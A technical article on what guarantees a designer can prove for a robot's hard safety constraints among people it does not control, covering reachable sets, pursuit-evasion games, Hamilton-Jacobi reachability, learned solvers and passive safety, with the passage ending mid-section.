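# Guaranteeing hard safety constraints for robots among agents they do not control

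## What a hard constraint is and what a guarantee contains

Control engineers often express the requirement that a robot not hurt people as a hard safety constraint, which is a condition on the robot and its surroundings that must hold at every moment and that the controller may not trade against speed, energy use or any other goal. Designers can sometimes prove that the condition will always hold inside a fenced factory cell, where they control everything that moves, but in a street, warehouse aisle or home they control only the robot. The people, vehicles and other machines nearby are called uncontrolled agents because the designer cannot set their actions, and any of them can break the constraint. Researchers in control theory, formal verification and motion planning have worked out what a designer can still prove there, and under what conditions.

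A robot delivers parcels along an office corridor where people walk, stop to talk and step out of doorways. Its designer wants to guarantee that it never touches a person.

### State, input, dynamics and delay

The state of the corridor at one instant is a list of numbers: the robot's position, heading and speed, and the position and speed of each person near it. The control input is the part that the controller sets, such as acceleration and steering rate. People contribute an input too. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the decision of another agent in the same place as a physical disturbance, as an outside input d that the robot's controller does not choose. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and both inputs into the next state. For time steps numbered k, and with d for the outside input, the rule in Schoellig,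 Müller and colleagues (2026), *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, reads

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)).

A real controller also takes time to sense, compute and act. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover to verify a family of obstacle-avoidance controllers, and their formulas show what that delay costs. Suppose that the robot travels at speed v, can brake at b, can accelerate at up to A, and may need as long as ε seconds to reach its next decision. To speed up safely towards a stationary obstacle it needs a clear distance of more than

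v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The term v²/2b is the ordinary braking distance. The rest covers the distance the robot travels before its next decision, plus the extra distance it needs to brake from the higher speed it has reached by then. At 1 m/s, with braking and acceleration both at 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the braking distance is 0.5 m and the rest is 0.44 m, so the delay nearly doubles the room the robot needs.

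### Hard constraints and soft objectives

Engineers write a hard constraint as h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a function of the state x. For the delivery robot, h could be the gap between its body and the nearest person, minus a margin of ten centimetres. Notation and sign vary between papers. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) also requires a function to stay at or above zero, while Schoellig and colleagues require theirs to stay at or below zero.

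The constraint covers only what h measures. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as avoiding an unsafe set of physical states, and contrasts it with hazards that geometry does not reveal, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. A proof about gaps in a corridor does not cover such hazards.

A robot can also meet the constraint now but be unable to keep meeting it. For example, a robot rolling at 1 m/s towards a parked trolley 30 cm away has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. If it cannot swerve either, it is in an inevitable collision state, which means it will collide whatever it does. The designer therefore needs the safe set, which contains the states from which the robot can keep h(x) ≥ 0 forever, given what the other agents may do.

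A soft objective expresses the same concern as a penalty. The controller may let h fall below zero by some amount s, and the penalty grows with s. Suppose that a contact adds 100 points and each second of lateness adds one. A controller that minimises the total will accept a contact that saves two minutes. Another soft form limits the expected total of violations. A robot allowed an expected one contact per thousand deliveries can stay within that limit and still hit someone in a given week. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks these soft forms below hard constraints, with constraints that hold with a stated probability in between.

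The choice between a hard and a soft constraint depends on how serious a single violation would be. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, assign people's values to the objective and their critical needs to the hard constraints. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where one violation is catastrophic, and accepts soft ones for preferences, for training in simulation and for lapses from which the system can recover. But hard constraints require an accurate model and a permitted action at every step, and they make the robot cautious. For the delivery robot, passing a person at a polite distance could well be a soft constraint, while not running into them is the natural candidate for a hard one.

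### Safety and liveness

"Never touch a person" is a safety property, which means that something bad does not happen. "The parcel reaches room 12" is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually does. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew this distinction informally, and Alpern and Schneider made it exact. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) recounts that a finite stretch of behaviour can permanently refute a safety property but can always continue in a way that satisfies a liveness property. One recorded contact refutes "never touch", but a robot that has waited outside room 12 for any length of time could still deliver the parcel. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that adding a deadline changes the classification. "Arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property because ten minutes without an arrival is enough to refute it.

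The same work observes that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. But a robot among people can't guarantee safety by doing nothing, since somebody can walk into it while it stands at its charging point. More generally, Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer point out in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness* that nobody can guarantee "never collide" if other agents actively try to cause a collision. Someone who may move anywhere can also block the robot's path for ever, so a liveness claim needs its own assumptions about people, usually more demanding ones. An assessor should ask for both claims, because a robot that freezes whenever a door opens may have a valid safety proof but do no useful work.

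### The four parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind is conditional: the property holds if the robot starts in certain states and moves as its model describes, and if the other agents stay within certain limits. Mitsch and colleagues write this as F → [α]G, which means that if F is true at the start, every run of the program α leads only to states where G is true. The program α describes the motion of both the robot and the obstacles, so it includes two of the guarantee's four parts, the robot's model and the limits on the other agents.

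| Part | In the theorem of Mitsch and colleagues | What it leaves uncovered in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The robot stands still | The controller takes over from a human operator while the robot is already rolling towards someone |
| The robot's dynamics | It can brake at b, accelerates at A at most, and decides at least every ε seconds | A wet floor halves the braking |
| Behaviour assumptions | Obstacles move continuously, at speed V or less, and otherwise as they like | A child runs faster than V |
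| Property | While the robot moves, its distance to every obstacle stays above zero | A person walks into the robot after it has stopped |

The property in the last row is passive safety, a weaker promise than "never touch".

A behaviour assumption is a stated limit on what uncontrolled agents may do, and here the only such limit is V. The clear distance depends heavily on V because a person can keep approaching while the robot stops, which takes 1.4 seconds with the numbers used above. If V is 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, the clear distance grows from 0.94 m to about 3 m. If V is 3 m/s, to allow for someone running, it grows to over 5 m, and in a busy corridor the robot will stand still for much of the day. Fisac and colleagues describe the same dilemma for any bound on an uncertain model. A generous bound shrinks the set of states in which the robot may operate freely, but a tight one may not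 cover what really happens, and then the theorem may not apply to the real system.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish abstract guarantees from operational ones. A proof establishes an abstract guarantee, which concerns a model. That guarantee becomes operational, and so applies to the real robot, only if its assumptions hold in a particular deployment. The survey extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on machines under software control. Assumptions about the environment and other agents made up 7.1% of the labels assigned, and assumptions about starting states 6.0%. Explicit assumptions about human behaviour were rarer still, though the survey excluded research on human interaction with such machines, which must lower that count. It also found that many safety claims hold only from a declared region of starting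 states, and warns that users may take them to hold everywhere.

Engineers call the full set of conditions the operational design domain. *Safety with Agency* (2025) compares it to a social contract between the robot's operator, the public and policymakers, because it sets the conditions under which the robot must operate safely. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) also includes the perception system that the safety check relies on.

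### The order of "for all" and "there exists"

Two guarantees can contain the same four parts and still differ in strength. Suppose that the robot and a walker meet head-on, too close for the robot to stop. The walker may step left or right, and the robot may swerve left or right. For each step there is a swerve that avoids contact. No single swerve avoids contact with both steps. In symbols, the statement

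for all d there exists u such that h(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0

is true here, and the statement

there exists u such that for all d, h(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0

is false. A few metres further back both are true, because braking works whichever way the walker steps.

Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, explain the difference by what each side knows. In discrete time, the input that comes second in the formula may depend on the first. A cautious designer therefore puts the other agents' input second, which gives them the advantage. The robot's delay is another reason for this order, because the robot must commit to an action before it can measure the walker's next step.

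Over many steps, the robot needs a policy, a rule that picks an action from the current state. Bajcsy and Fisac define the safe set as the states from which a single robot policy can avoid failure at all times against every human policy the assumptions allow. This condition is weaker than requiring one fixed path that avoids everything people might do, because a policy can react to what they have done so far. It is stronger than requiring a separate safe path for each possible future, since the robot could use those paths only if it could foresee which future was coming. A planner that predicts one future and avoids the people in it provides a weaker guarantee than any of these.

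In continuous time, the order of the symbols in a formula does not reliably show what information each side has when it acts, so a reader of the proof has to check this. A feedback controller can respond to a disturbance arbitrarily fast. Kaynama and colleagues put the disturbance first in their formula, but as a strategy that may respond to the control, and they note that the disturbance still has a slight advantage.

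### Who else is in the corridor

The corridor is an open environment, meaning that uncontrolled agents can enter and leave it without agreeing beforehand on how they will behave. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of methods for predicting what others will do, found that almost all the work it covered instead assumed a fixed number of agents, all present from the start. *PLATO* (2026) extends openness to include changes in the tasks and in the agents' goals or capabilities, such as when a walker takes out a phone and stops looking ahead.

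A safety guarantee for a robot among agents it does not control cannot depend on a list of those agents. Mitsch and colleagues instead check the robot's choice against an arbitrary obstacle. Their proof holds for every possible obstacle, so it holds for the nearest one, however many there are.

People also differ in how they treat the robot. A cooperative person helps to avoid a collision, but the robot seldom knows how much help to expect. *AVOCADO* (2024), a collision-avoidance method, estimates this during the encounter. An indifferent person stays on course whatever the robot does. *Prediction-for-CompAction* (2024) treats such people as moving objects that never react, so the robot must do all the avoiding, and it assumes that nobody suddenly changes direction. A careless person could avoid the robot, and others may expect them to, but they don't consider collisions when deciding what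 to do. *Implicit Multiagent Coordination at Unsignalized Intersections via Multimodal Inference* (2020) put one such agent among others that did try to avoid collisions. It compared planners by how often collisions occurred, which doesn't guarantee that any planner will prevent them. A hostile person tries to cause contact.

A worst-case guarantee does not require the robot to tell hostile people from friendly ones. It treats everyone as an adversary within the stated limits and covers any movement that stays inside them. With a speed limit of 1.5 m/s, the guarantee covers a hostile colleague who walks at 1.4 m/s but not a friendly child who sprints. The designer can set the limits to include every physically possible action, only normal conduct, or something in between. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of ruling out people who knowingly do something harmful. The narrower the limits, the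 more the guarantee relies on people being careful.

### Four causes of collisions

Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, lists four reasons why robots collide: hardware failures (such as a failed brake), software bugs (such as a truncation error), perception errors (such as an undetected person) and reasoning errors, in which the robot makes a wrong decision. Hard constraints and the proofs about them deal mainly with reasoning errors and assume that the other three do not occur. The proof for the delivery robot assumes that the brakes deliver b, that the program finishes within ε, and that the sensors detect everyone who matters. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) likewise says that guarantees for robots of every build depend on an accurate model, what the robot can observe, real-time computation and actuators strong enough to carry out the command.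 The assumption about perception deserves particular suspicion, because Li and colleagues found that safety guarantees seldom specify what they require of perception.

### The designer's choices

The designer of the delivery robot must first ask whether any controller could keep the constraint in this corridor. If none could guarantee "never touch a person", the designer must replace it with a weaker promise, such as being at rest whenever a contact occurs. The designer must then assume limits on what people may do, tight enough to leave the robot some room to move but loose enough that people actually stay within them. Only then can the designer build the constraint into the control loop, so that no command from the route planner takes the robot out of its safe set. The designer must also check that a single action can keep the robot clear of both the person ahead and the trolley behind.

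People will sometimes exceed the limits assumed for their behaviour, so the robot needs a monitor that detects this and a fallback manoeuvre that is always ready. The designer must also decide in advance which constraint to relax when no action satisfies them all. Where no limit on people's behaviour is believable, the strongest possible guarantee may be a bound on the probability of a violation. Whatever the guarantee, someone must check it against tests and actual collisions.

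## Testing whether any robot could keep the constraint

Before building a controller, a designer who wants to promise "never touch a person" should find out whether any controller could keep that promise. In an ordinary corridor, none could if people may do anything they are physically capable of. Researchers have reached this conclusion in several ways, but a few of their arguments show only that one way of planning fails. A designer who mistakes such an argument for a proof of impossibility may drop a promise that the robot could have kept.

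### Inevitable collision states

*Inevitable Collision States* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) introduced the idea of a state from which the robot will collide whatever it does. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall two metres away. At walking pace, such states extend little beyond the obstacle itself. But stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so doubling a robot's speed quadruples the distance at which a collision becomes inevitable.

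Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, write the definition in symbols. A state is an inevitable collision state if

for all u there exist t and i such that A(u(t)) ∩ Bᵢ(t) ≠ ∅.

Here u is a complete plan of future inputs, A(u(t)) is the space that the robot's body fills at time t under that plan, and Bᵢ(t) is the space that obstacle i fills at the same time. The robot has infinitely many possible plans, so a computer can try only some of them. If one of those stays clear forever, the state is not an inevitable collision state. If they all fail, an untried plan might still work, so a cautious checker may classify a state as an inevitable collision state even though an escape exists.

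The formula also treats Bᵢ(t) as known. It is known for a parked trolley, but nobody knows where a person will be in five seconds, and Althoff and colleagues conclude that inevitable collision states cannot be identified in such cases. To apply the idea to people, a designer has to choose what "inevitable" means. In the stronger sense, a collision will happen whatever the robot and the people do. In the weaker sense, people can force a collision whatever the robot does. For a robot 30 cm from a trolley at 1 m/s, a collision is inevitable in the stronger sense. For a robot standing in a corridor with one healthy adult, it is inevitable only in the weaker sense, and the robot nearly always comes to no harm. The impossibility arguments below use the weaker sense.

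### The surrounded car

The best-known of these arguments comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. They describe a car on a motorway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. No action is absolutely safe for this car, because the car behind may hit it if it brakes, speeding up or steering brings it closer to another car, and any of the surrounding cars can swerve into it if it holds its course.

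Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that every highway with more than two lanes leads to that position, so a car forbidden to enter it would have to stay in the parking lot. Another driver could still hit the car while it was parked.

The argument is sound, but it assumes that neighbours may do anything, including ramming. Drivers spend hours surrounded in this way and mostly arrive unharmed, because the people around them are trying not to crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their remedy, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), on that fact. Under RSS, the designer promises only that the car will never cause an accident, provided that others behave reasonably.

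### Reachable sets that fill the corridor

Fraichard reaches a similar conclusion for robots among people, without assuming that anyone will ram the robot. If a robot has a complete model of the future that extends far enough ahead, and enough time to compute with it, a designer can formally guarantee that no collision will ever take place. A robot among people has no such model, and neither of the two substitutes Fraichard describes restores the guarantee.

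One conservative substitute is to compute a reachable set for each person, which contains every position the person could occupy by a given time, and keep the robot out of it. On open floor, the set for someone whose top speed is V is a disc of radius Vt after t seconds. In a closed corridor 10 m long, a person who starts at one end and walks at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere in the first 4 m after two seconds and anywhere in the corridor after five. For someone who starts in the middle, the set fills the corridor after only 2.5 seconds. Once it does, every trajectory ends in a possible collision, so every state counts as an inevitable collision state and the planner has no trajectory that it can prove safe.

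The other substitute is a probability distribution over where people will go. It doesn't fill the corridor in the same way, but Fraichard argues that it lets the designer only minimise the risk of collision, not strictly guarantee safety. He concludes that absolute safety among people is impossible to guarantee. The 2014 survey *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* also notes that without assumptions about the obstacles, nobody can guarantee that a viable path exists.

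The reachable-set argument proves less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the sets fill the whole environment only if the environment is bounded. On open ground, a robot faster than V can stay ahead of the growing disc forever. Second, the argument covers only fixed trajectories, while a real robot follows a policy that can react to what it sees. In a narrow corridor that forms a 40 m loop, a person moving at 2 m/s could be anywhere after ten seconds, so no fixed trajectory is safe. But if we ignore reaction delay, a robot that can also move at 2 m/s can watch the person and retreat at the same pace to keep the gap from closing, although a second person coming the other way would trap it.

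A plan that avoids every reachable set is safe, but the robot may still be able to keep the constraint when no such plan exists. Showing that it can't requires a proof that people could force it to break the constraint even if it reacted as well as possible.

### Pursuers as fast as the robot

One idealised case has an exact answer. The robot and the people are points on an unbounded plane, they all have the same top speed, and they can change direction instantly. The people, here called pursuers, are trying to catch the robot. They can catch it if it is strictly inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all, which for three pursuers is a triangle. Otherwise it can escape. *k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas* (Bopardikar and Suri, 2018) treats this as the simplest case of a turn-based game in which k pursuers must reach the robot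 together and the robot moves first in each turn. The reasoning below instead assumes continuous motion, with every top speed set to 1 m/s.

If the robot is not strictly inside the hull, one can draw a straight line through it that has no pursuers on one side. The robot heads for the empty side, at right angles to the line and at full speed. Let n be that direction, as a vector of length 1, and let r be the starting position of some pursuer relative to the robot, so that r·n ≤ 0. After t seconds, the squared distance between the robot and the pursuer's starting point is

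|tn − r|² = t² − 2t(r·n) + |r|² > t².

The pursuer has covered a distance of at most t, so it has not arrived. This holds for every pursuer at every time, so the robot escapes.

If the robot is strictly inside, each pursuer can match the part of the robot's velocity that is at right angles to the line between them and use the rest of its speed to close in. Its bearing from the robot then never changes. If the robot runs at full speed at an angle θ from the direction of a pursuer, the gap between them shrinks at 2cos θ m/s when θ is below 90° and stays the same otherwise. Because the pursuers surround the robot, every direction it can take lies less than 90° from the bearing of at least one of them. Since the bearings are fixed, the angle between the robot's direction and the nearest bearing never exceeds some β below 90° during the chase, a step that Bopardikar and Suri prove for their turn-based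 game. The sum of the gaps therefore shrinks at a rate of at least 2cos β m/s or 1 m/s, whichever is smaller, so one of the gaps must reach zero.

Suppose three pursuers are at (0, 2), (−2, −1) and (2, −1), with distances in metres, and the robot is at (0, 0), the centre of their triangle. The robot's best direction is straight down, midway between the two lower pursuers, but each of them is only 63.4° off that path, so both gaps shrink at 0.89 m/s. The two pursuers meet the robot at (0, −2.5) after 2.5 seconds. The robot's gaps to the three pursuers initially add up to 6.47 m, so it cannot last longer than about 7.3 seconds whatever it does.

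If the robot instead starts at (0, −1.5), it is half a metre outside the triangle, whose bottom edge is at height −1. It runs straight down and the pursuers never catch it, although it started closer to the two lower pursuers than before.

The pursuers can win without talking to each other, but they must all follow the rule, and each must see the robot's velocity at the moment it changes. Ordinary pedestrians will not do this. The condition covers when people could catch the robot, which is what matters for a worst-case guarantee, but not how often they would.

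### Faster people, walls and real bodies

Corridors differ from the idealised plane in ways that mostly count against the robot.

People are often faster than the robot, and then a single pursuer can catch it. Someone who walks at 1.5 m/s straight at a robot that flees at 1 m/s gains at least half a metre every second, so a lead of 10 m lasts at most 20 seconds. *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* (Patra, Surve and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group of pursuers at least as fast as the robot can keep it inside their hull without knowing which way it is heading. When the robot reaches the edge between two pursuers, both move outwards, so that the edge retreats at least as fast as the robot can advance. If the robot is strictly slower than the pursuers, they can also catch it in finite time, and the paper gives an upper bound on that time.

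Walls remove the escape route. A wall 2.5 m below the robot at (0, −1.5) would end its run after 2.5 seconds. Bopardikar and Suri prove that capture is always possible in their turn-based game if the area is bounded and convex, wherever the robot starts. For continuous motion, Besicovitch showed that a man in a closed arena can evade an equally fast lion forever, although the lion can get arbitrarily close. But a robot and a person have bodies, so they would touch if they got that close.

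Body size also changes the result on the open plane. Let R be the distance between the centres of the robot and a person when they touch. If the robot escapes in a straight line, a pursuer that starts a distance a behind the dividing line can eventually come almost as close as a, but no closer. To be sure of escaping along this route, the robot must therefore start at least R outside the hull. At (0, −1.5) it is 0.5 m outside, so if R is 0.6 m, either of the lower pursuers can touch it after it has run straight down for about 19 seconds.

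*Guaranteeing Safety in Spatially Situated Agents* (Kohout, Hendler and Musliner, 1996) derives similar safety conditions for another idealised case, the "asteroid avoidance problem", in which a robot must get past moving obstacles. The conditions relate the number, size and speed of the obstacles to the robot's top speed. They are both necessary and sufficient for the simple version of the problem, but only sufficient for a more realistic one. A designer whose robot has momentum, a turning limit and walls around it needs a more general method.

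### The differential game

The general method treats an encounter as a differential game, a contest in which the players steer the same system continuously through time. The robot is one player, and all the people together are the other. The score is the smallest value that h, the function in the hard constraint h(x) ≥ 0, takes during the encounter. For the delivery robot this is the closest that anyone comes, minus the margin. The robot tries to make the score as large as possible and the people try to make it as small as possible. The score under best play on both sides, starting from state x at time t, is the value of the game:

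V(x, t) = inf over δ, sup over u, of the smallest h(x(s)) for s between t and T.

T is the end of the period under study, u is the robot's input over that period, and δ is a rule by which the people choose their input based on the robot's. This rule may depend on the robot's past and current input, but not on its future input. "Inf" and "sup" are generalized forms of minimum and maximum.

Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, set out what the sign of V means. If V is positive, then for every rule the people could follow, the robot has an input that keeps h above zero until T. If V is negative, the people have a rule that drives h below zero whatever the robot does. Zero is the borderline. The reachable-set argument could not supply this test because it did not allow the robot to react. The sign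 also gives a precise definition of inevitable collision. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* uses the sign of such a function to separate states where the robot can still avoid a collision from states where it cannot, and the calculation can include adversarial movement by the obstacles.

One can compute V by working backwards from T. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use a version with time steps. Written with h, it is

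V(x, k) = min{ h(x), max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d), k+1) },

with V = h at the last step. The worst separation from now on is either the present one or the worst one after the next step, whichever is smaller. For that next step the robot picks its best action u, and the people then pick their most damaging reply d.

As the time steps shrink to nothing, this rule turns into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. In the form that Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, give for avoiding an unsafe set, it reads

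min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), h(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = h(x),

where

H(x, p) = max over u, min over d, of p·f(x, u, d),

and f now gives the rate at which the state changes. The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V increases fastest, and H is the rate at which the robot can raise V by moving while the people do their best to lower it. At every state, one of the two terms inside the braces is zero and the other is zero or positive. When the first is zero, the closest approach is still to come. When the second is zero, the closest approach is happening now.

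A small example shows both cases. The robot is in a straight corridor without end and can back away from a person at up to 1 m/s. Momentum is left out, z is the distance between them, and they touch at 0.6 m, so h = z − 0.6. If the person's top speed is 1.5 m/s, then H = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the solution is

V = z − 0.6 − 0.5(T − t).

The robot needs a gap of more than 5.6 m to stay safe for 10 seconds, and more than 30.6 m to stay safe for a minute. No gap is large enough to keep it safe forever. If the person's top speed is 0.8 m/s instead, H is +0.2 and the robot can always hold its distance. The closest approach is then the current distance, so V equals h, and the robot can stay safe forever from any state in which it isn't already touching the person.

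The states where V is positive make up the safe set for the period up to T. To guarantee safety indefinitely, the designer has to let T grow and see which states remain in the set. The calculation also supplies a controller. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) show in their tutorial on the method, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, that a robot that starts in the safe set stays there if it always picks the u that achieves the maximum in H.

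Their tutorial also distinguishes a backward reachable set from a backward reachable tube. The set contains the states from which the other player can cause a collision exactly at time T, while the tube contains those from which it can cause one at any time up to T. A safety claim needs the tube because a check at five seconds alone might miss somebody who could brush against the robot at two seconds and be well past it by five.

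### The cost of an exact answer

The standard way to solve the equation is to store V on a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For the delivery robot and one person on open floor, four variables may be enough: the robot's speed and rate of turn, and the person's position relative to the robot in two coordinates. At 100 grid points per variable, the grid holds 100 million values, or about 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Each additional person adds at least two variables and multiplies the total by at least 10,000, so the grid takes at least 4 terabytes for two people and at least 40,000 terabytes for three.

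Designers can save some of this work by splitting certain systems into smaller parts and solving those separately, as Bansal and colleagues describe. But a robot that is safe from each of two people may not be safe from both together, so solving the game for one person at a time does not guarantee safety.

### What learned solvers can do

Many researchers now replace the grid with a neural network, which allows many more variables. In DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, the network takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Training picks random states and times, measures the residual (how far the network is from satisfying the equation there), and adjusts the network to reduce it.

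In 2026 these solvers handled problems far too large for any grid. Feng and colleagues report accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 variables. They also trained a safety filter for racing that takes in over 16,000 numbers from the car's surroundings, and it worked on a physical radio-controlled car. Li, Verma and colleagues solved pursuit games with 2 to 50 variables. With two variables they could compare the result with a grid, and the volume of the unsafe region was off by only 0.11%. With 50 they could not, so they simulated encounters from 2,048 random starting states. Of the states that the network classed as safe, 96.4% were safe in simulation, compared with 99.1% with ten variables. However, both players in these simulations used strategies derived from the same network, and a better pursuer might have found more failures. The game with 50 variables also consists of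 25 separate pursuer-evader pairs, which is a simpler structure than 25 people around one robot.

The direction of the network's errors matters as well as their rate. If its V is too low, the robot is needlessly cautious, but if it is too high, the robot treats an unsafe state as safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, point out that DeepReach penalises both errors equally, even though only the second is dangerous. Their method, also called ConDR, trains the network to satisfy a shifted version of the equation. The exact solution of the shifted equation is never above the true V, and is below it by at most a chosen margin ε times the time remaining.

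A trained network only approximates that solution, but the change helps. In a three-variable game between two aircraft, ConDR's estimate was at or below the true value in 96% of states, compared with 66% for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues then used the networks as safety filters, which took control whenever the estimate of V fell to zero or below. They started each encounter from a state that the exact solution classes as safe, and counted collisions.

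| Game between two aircraft | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, pursuer steers straight at the other aircraft | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 3 variables, pursuer uses a learned worst-case strategy | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 6 variables, pursuer steers straight at the other aircraft | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 6 variables, pursuer uses a learned worst-case strategy | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

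All four rows describe the same physical game, but the lower two give each aircraft's own position and heading, while the upper two give only the relative ones. ConDR's collision rate against the cleverer pursuer still rises from 0.4% to 7.8%. The aircraft could in principle have avoided all these collisions, so a filter of this kind is much better than no filter but does not yet provide a hard guarantee.

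### What learned solvers can certify

Turning an estimate into a guarantee requires a bound on the network's error. Sampling is the easier way to get one. Givens and colleagues measured the error at 200,000 random points and derived a bound that holds, with 99.9% confidence, over 99% of the region they sampled. They acknowledge that their theorem requires a bound that holds everywhere, which no finite sample can supply. The remaining 1% matters more than usual in a game, since an adversary does not pick states at random and may steer towards those where the network is wrong.

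Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, certify the controller as well as the learned safe set. They draw starting states at random from the set, simulate the robot from each, and count the failures. By their formula, 688 simulations without a failure give 99.9% confidence that the robot succeeds from at least 99% of the set. Each simulation allows for any disturbance within a known bound, but the obstacles are stationary discs. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, start with a coarse certificate of this kind and refine it while the robot moves, to recover safe states that the coarse version excluded.

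Formal verification can bound the residual at every state in the region of interest. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) does this with a satisfiability-modulo-theories solver, an automated reasoning tool. When the solver finds a point that breaks the bound, the method trains the network further on that point. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray note that this gives sound limits on the reachable set but does not certify the controller derived from it.

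In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) verify a safe set together with a backup controller, and their filter kept a small racing car from violating its constraints on a real track. But their equation for the car's motion has no term for other agents. The proof covers one fixed backup controller, and it applies to the real car only if a neural model of the car's motion is exact throughout the certified set. Verification is also NP-hard, so computing time can grow very quickly with the network's size.

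An assessor who sees the phrase "certified neural safety" should check whether the verified equations include the outside input d. If they don't, the certificate may well cover walls but not people. The assessor should also check whether the bound holds for every state or only for most of them.

### What impossibility does and does not show

Each impossibility proof assumes that the other agents have a particular power, and it no longer applies if they lack it. The neighbours of the surrounded car may ram it. The person in Fraichard's corridor may go anywhere at any moment. The pursuers around the robot hunt it together and are as fast as it is. In the endless corridor, a robot that backs away at 1 m/s has no permanently safe state if the person can walk at 1.5 m/s, but with the same robot and constraint, every state short of contact is permanently safe if the person's limit is 0.8 m/s.

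If the designer narrows what people may do or weakens the safety property, every strategy that kept the robot safe before still does, so the safe set can only grow or stay the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely mainly on limits to what others may do. Fraichard prefers a weaker property, under the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." Either way, the guarantee is conditional, and the impossibility proofs apply only if its conditions still leave people the power that the proofs rely on.

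A conditional promise can fail the test too. A designer may assume a plausible walking speed, solve the game and find that V is negative in every state the robot would normally be in. If the solution is exact, a better controller will not help, and the designer has to change the robot, the building or the promise. If the result comes from a finite list of manoeuvres or from reachable sets, the method may just have been too cautious.

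In any space that people can walk into, an assessor doesn't need to examine a robot's controller to reject the claim that the robot will never touch anyone, whatever people do.

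## Choosing a promise the robot can keep

A designer who gives up the promise that a robot will never touch a person needs another promise to replace it. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer suggest judging a robot by whether it ever causes a collision, rather than whether it is ever involved in one. RSS applies the same idea to cars. The new promise depends on the robot's own conduct, which the designer controls. It could also protect a whole group of machines. If every collision has exactly one party at fault, and no machine is ever at fault, no avoidable collision can happen.

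Guilt is hard to define precisely enough for a proof. Under the simplest rule, whoever was moving is guilty, so a robot avoids guilt by being at rest whenever a contact occurs. This is called passive safety, and Fraichard gives two reasons for accepting it. The first is that it provides at least one guarantee that holds among people. The second is that if everyone follows it, nobody collides, since two separate bodies can touch only if at least one of them moves. Fraichard thinks it reasonable to assume that people are also trying to avoid collisions.

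Mitsch and colleagues proved four promises of this kind with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. They took the definitions of two of them, passive safety and passive friendly safety, from *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009). In the formulas below, p is the robot's position, s is its speed and o is the position of any obstacle, which may be a person. As before, the robot brakes at b, accelerates at no more than A and makes a decision at least every ε seconds, and V is the top speed of everyone else.

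### Static safety

Static safety means that the robot never touches a stationary obstacle:

‖p − o‖ > 0 at all times.

The robot alone is responsible for avoiding collisions, because the obstacles are assumed never to move. It may accelerate only if its clear distance exceeds the minimum given earlier for a stationary obstacle. For a robot at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.1 seconds, that minimum is 0.41 m. The proof covers walls and furniture but not a person standing still, who may start to walk.

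### Passive safety and its distance

Passive safety allows the obstacles to move, but covers only the time when the robot is moving too:

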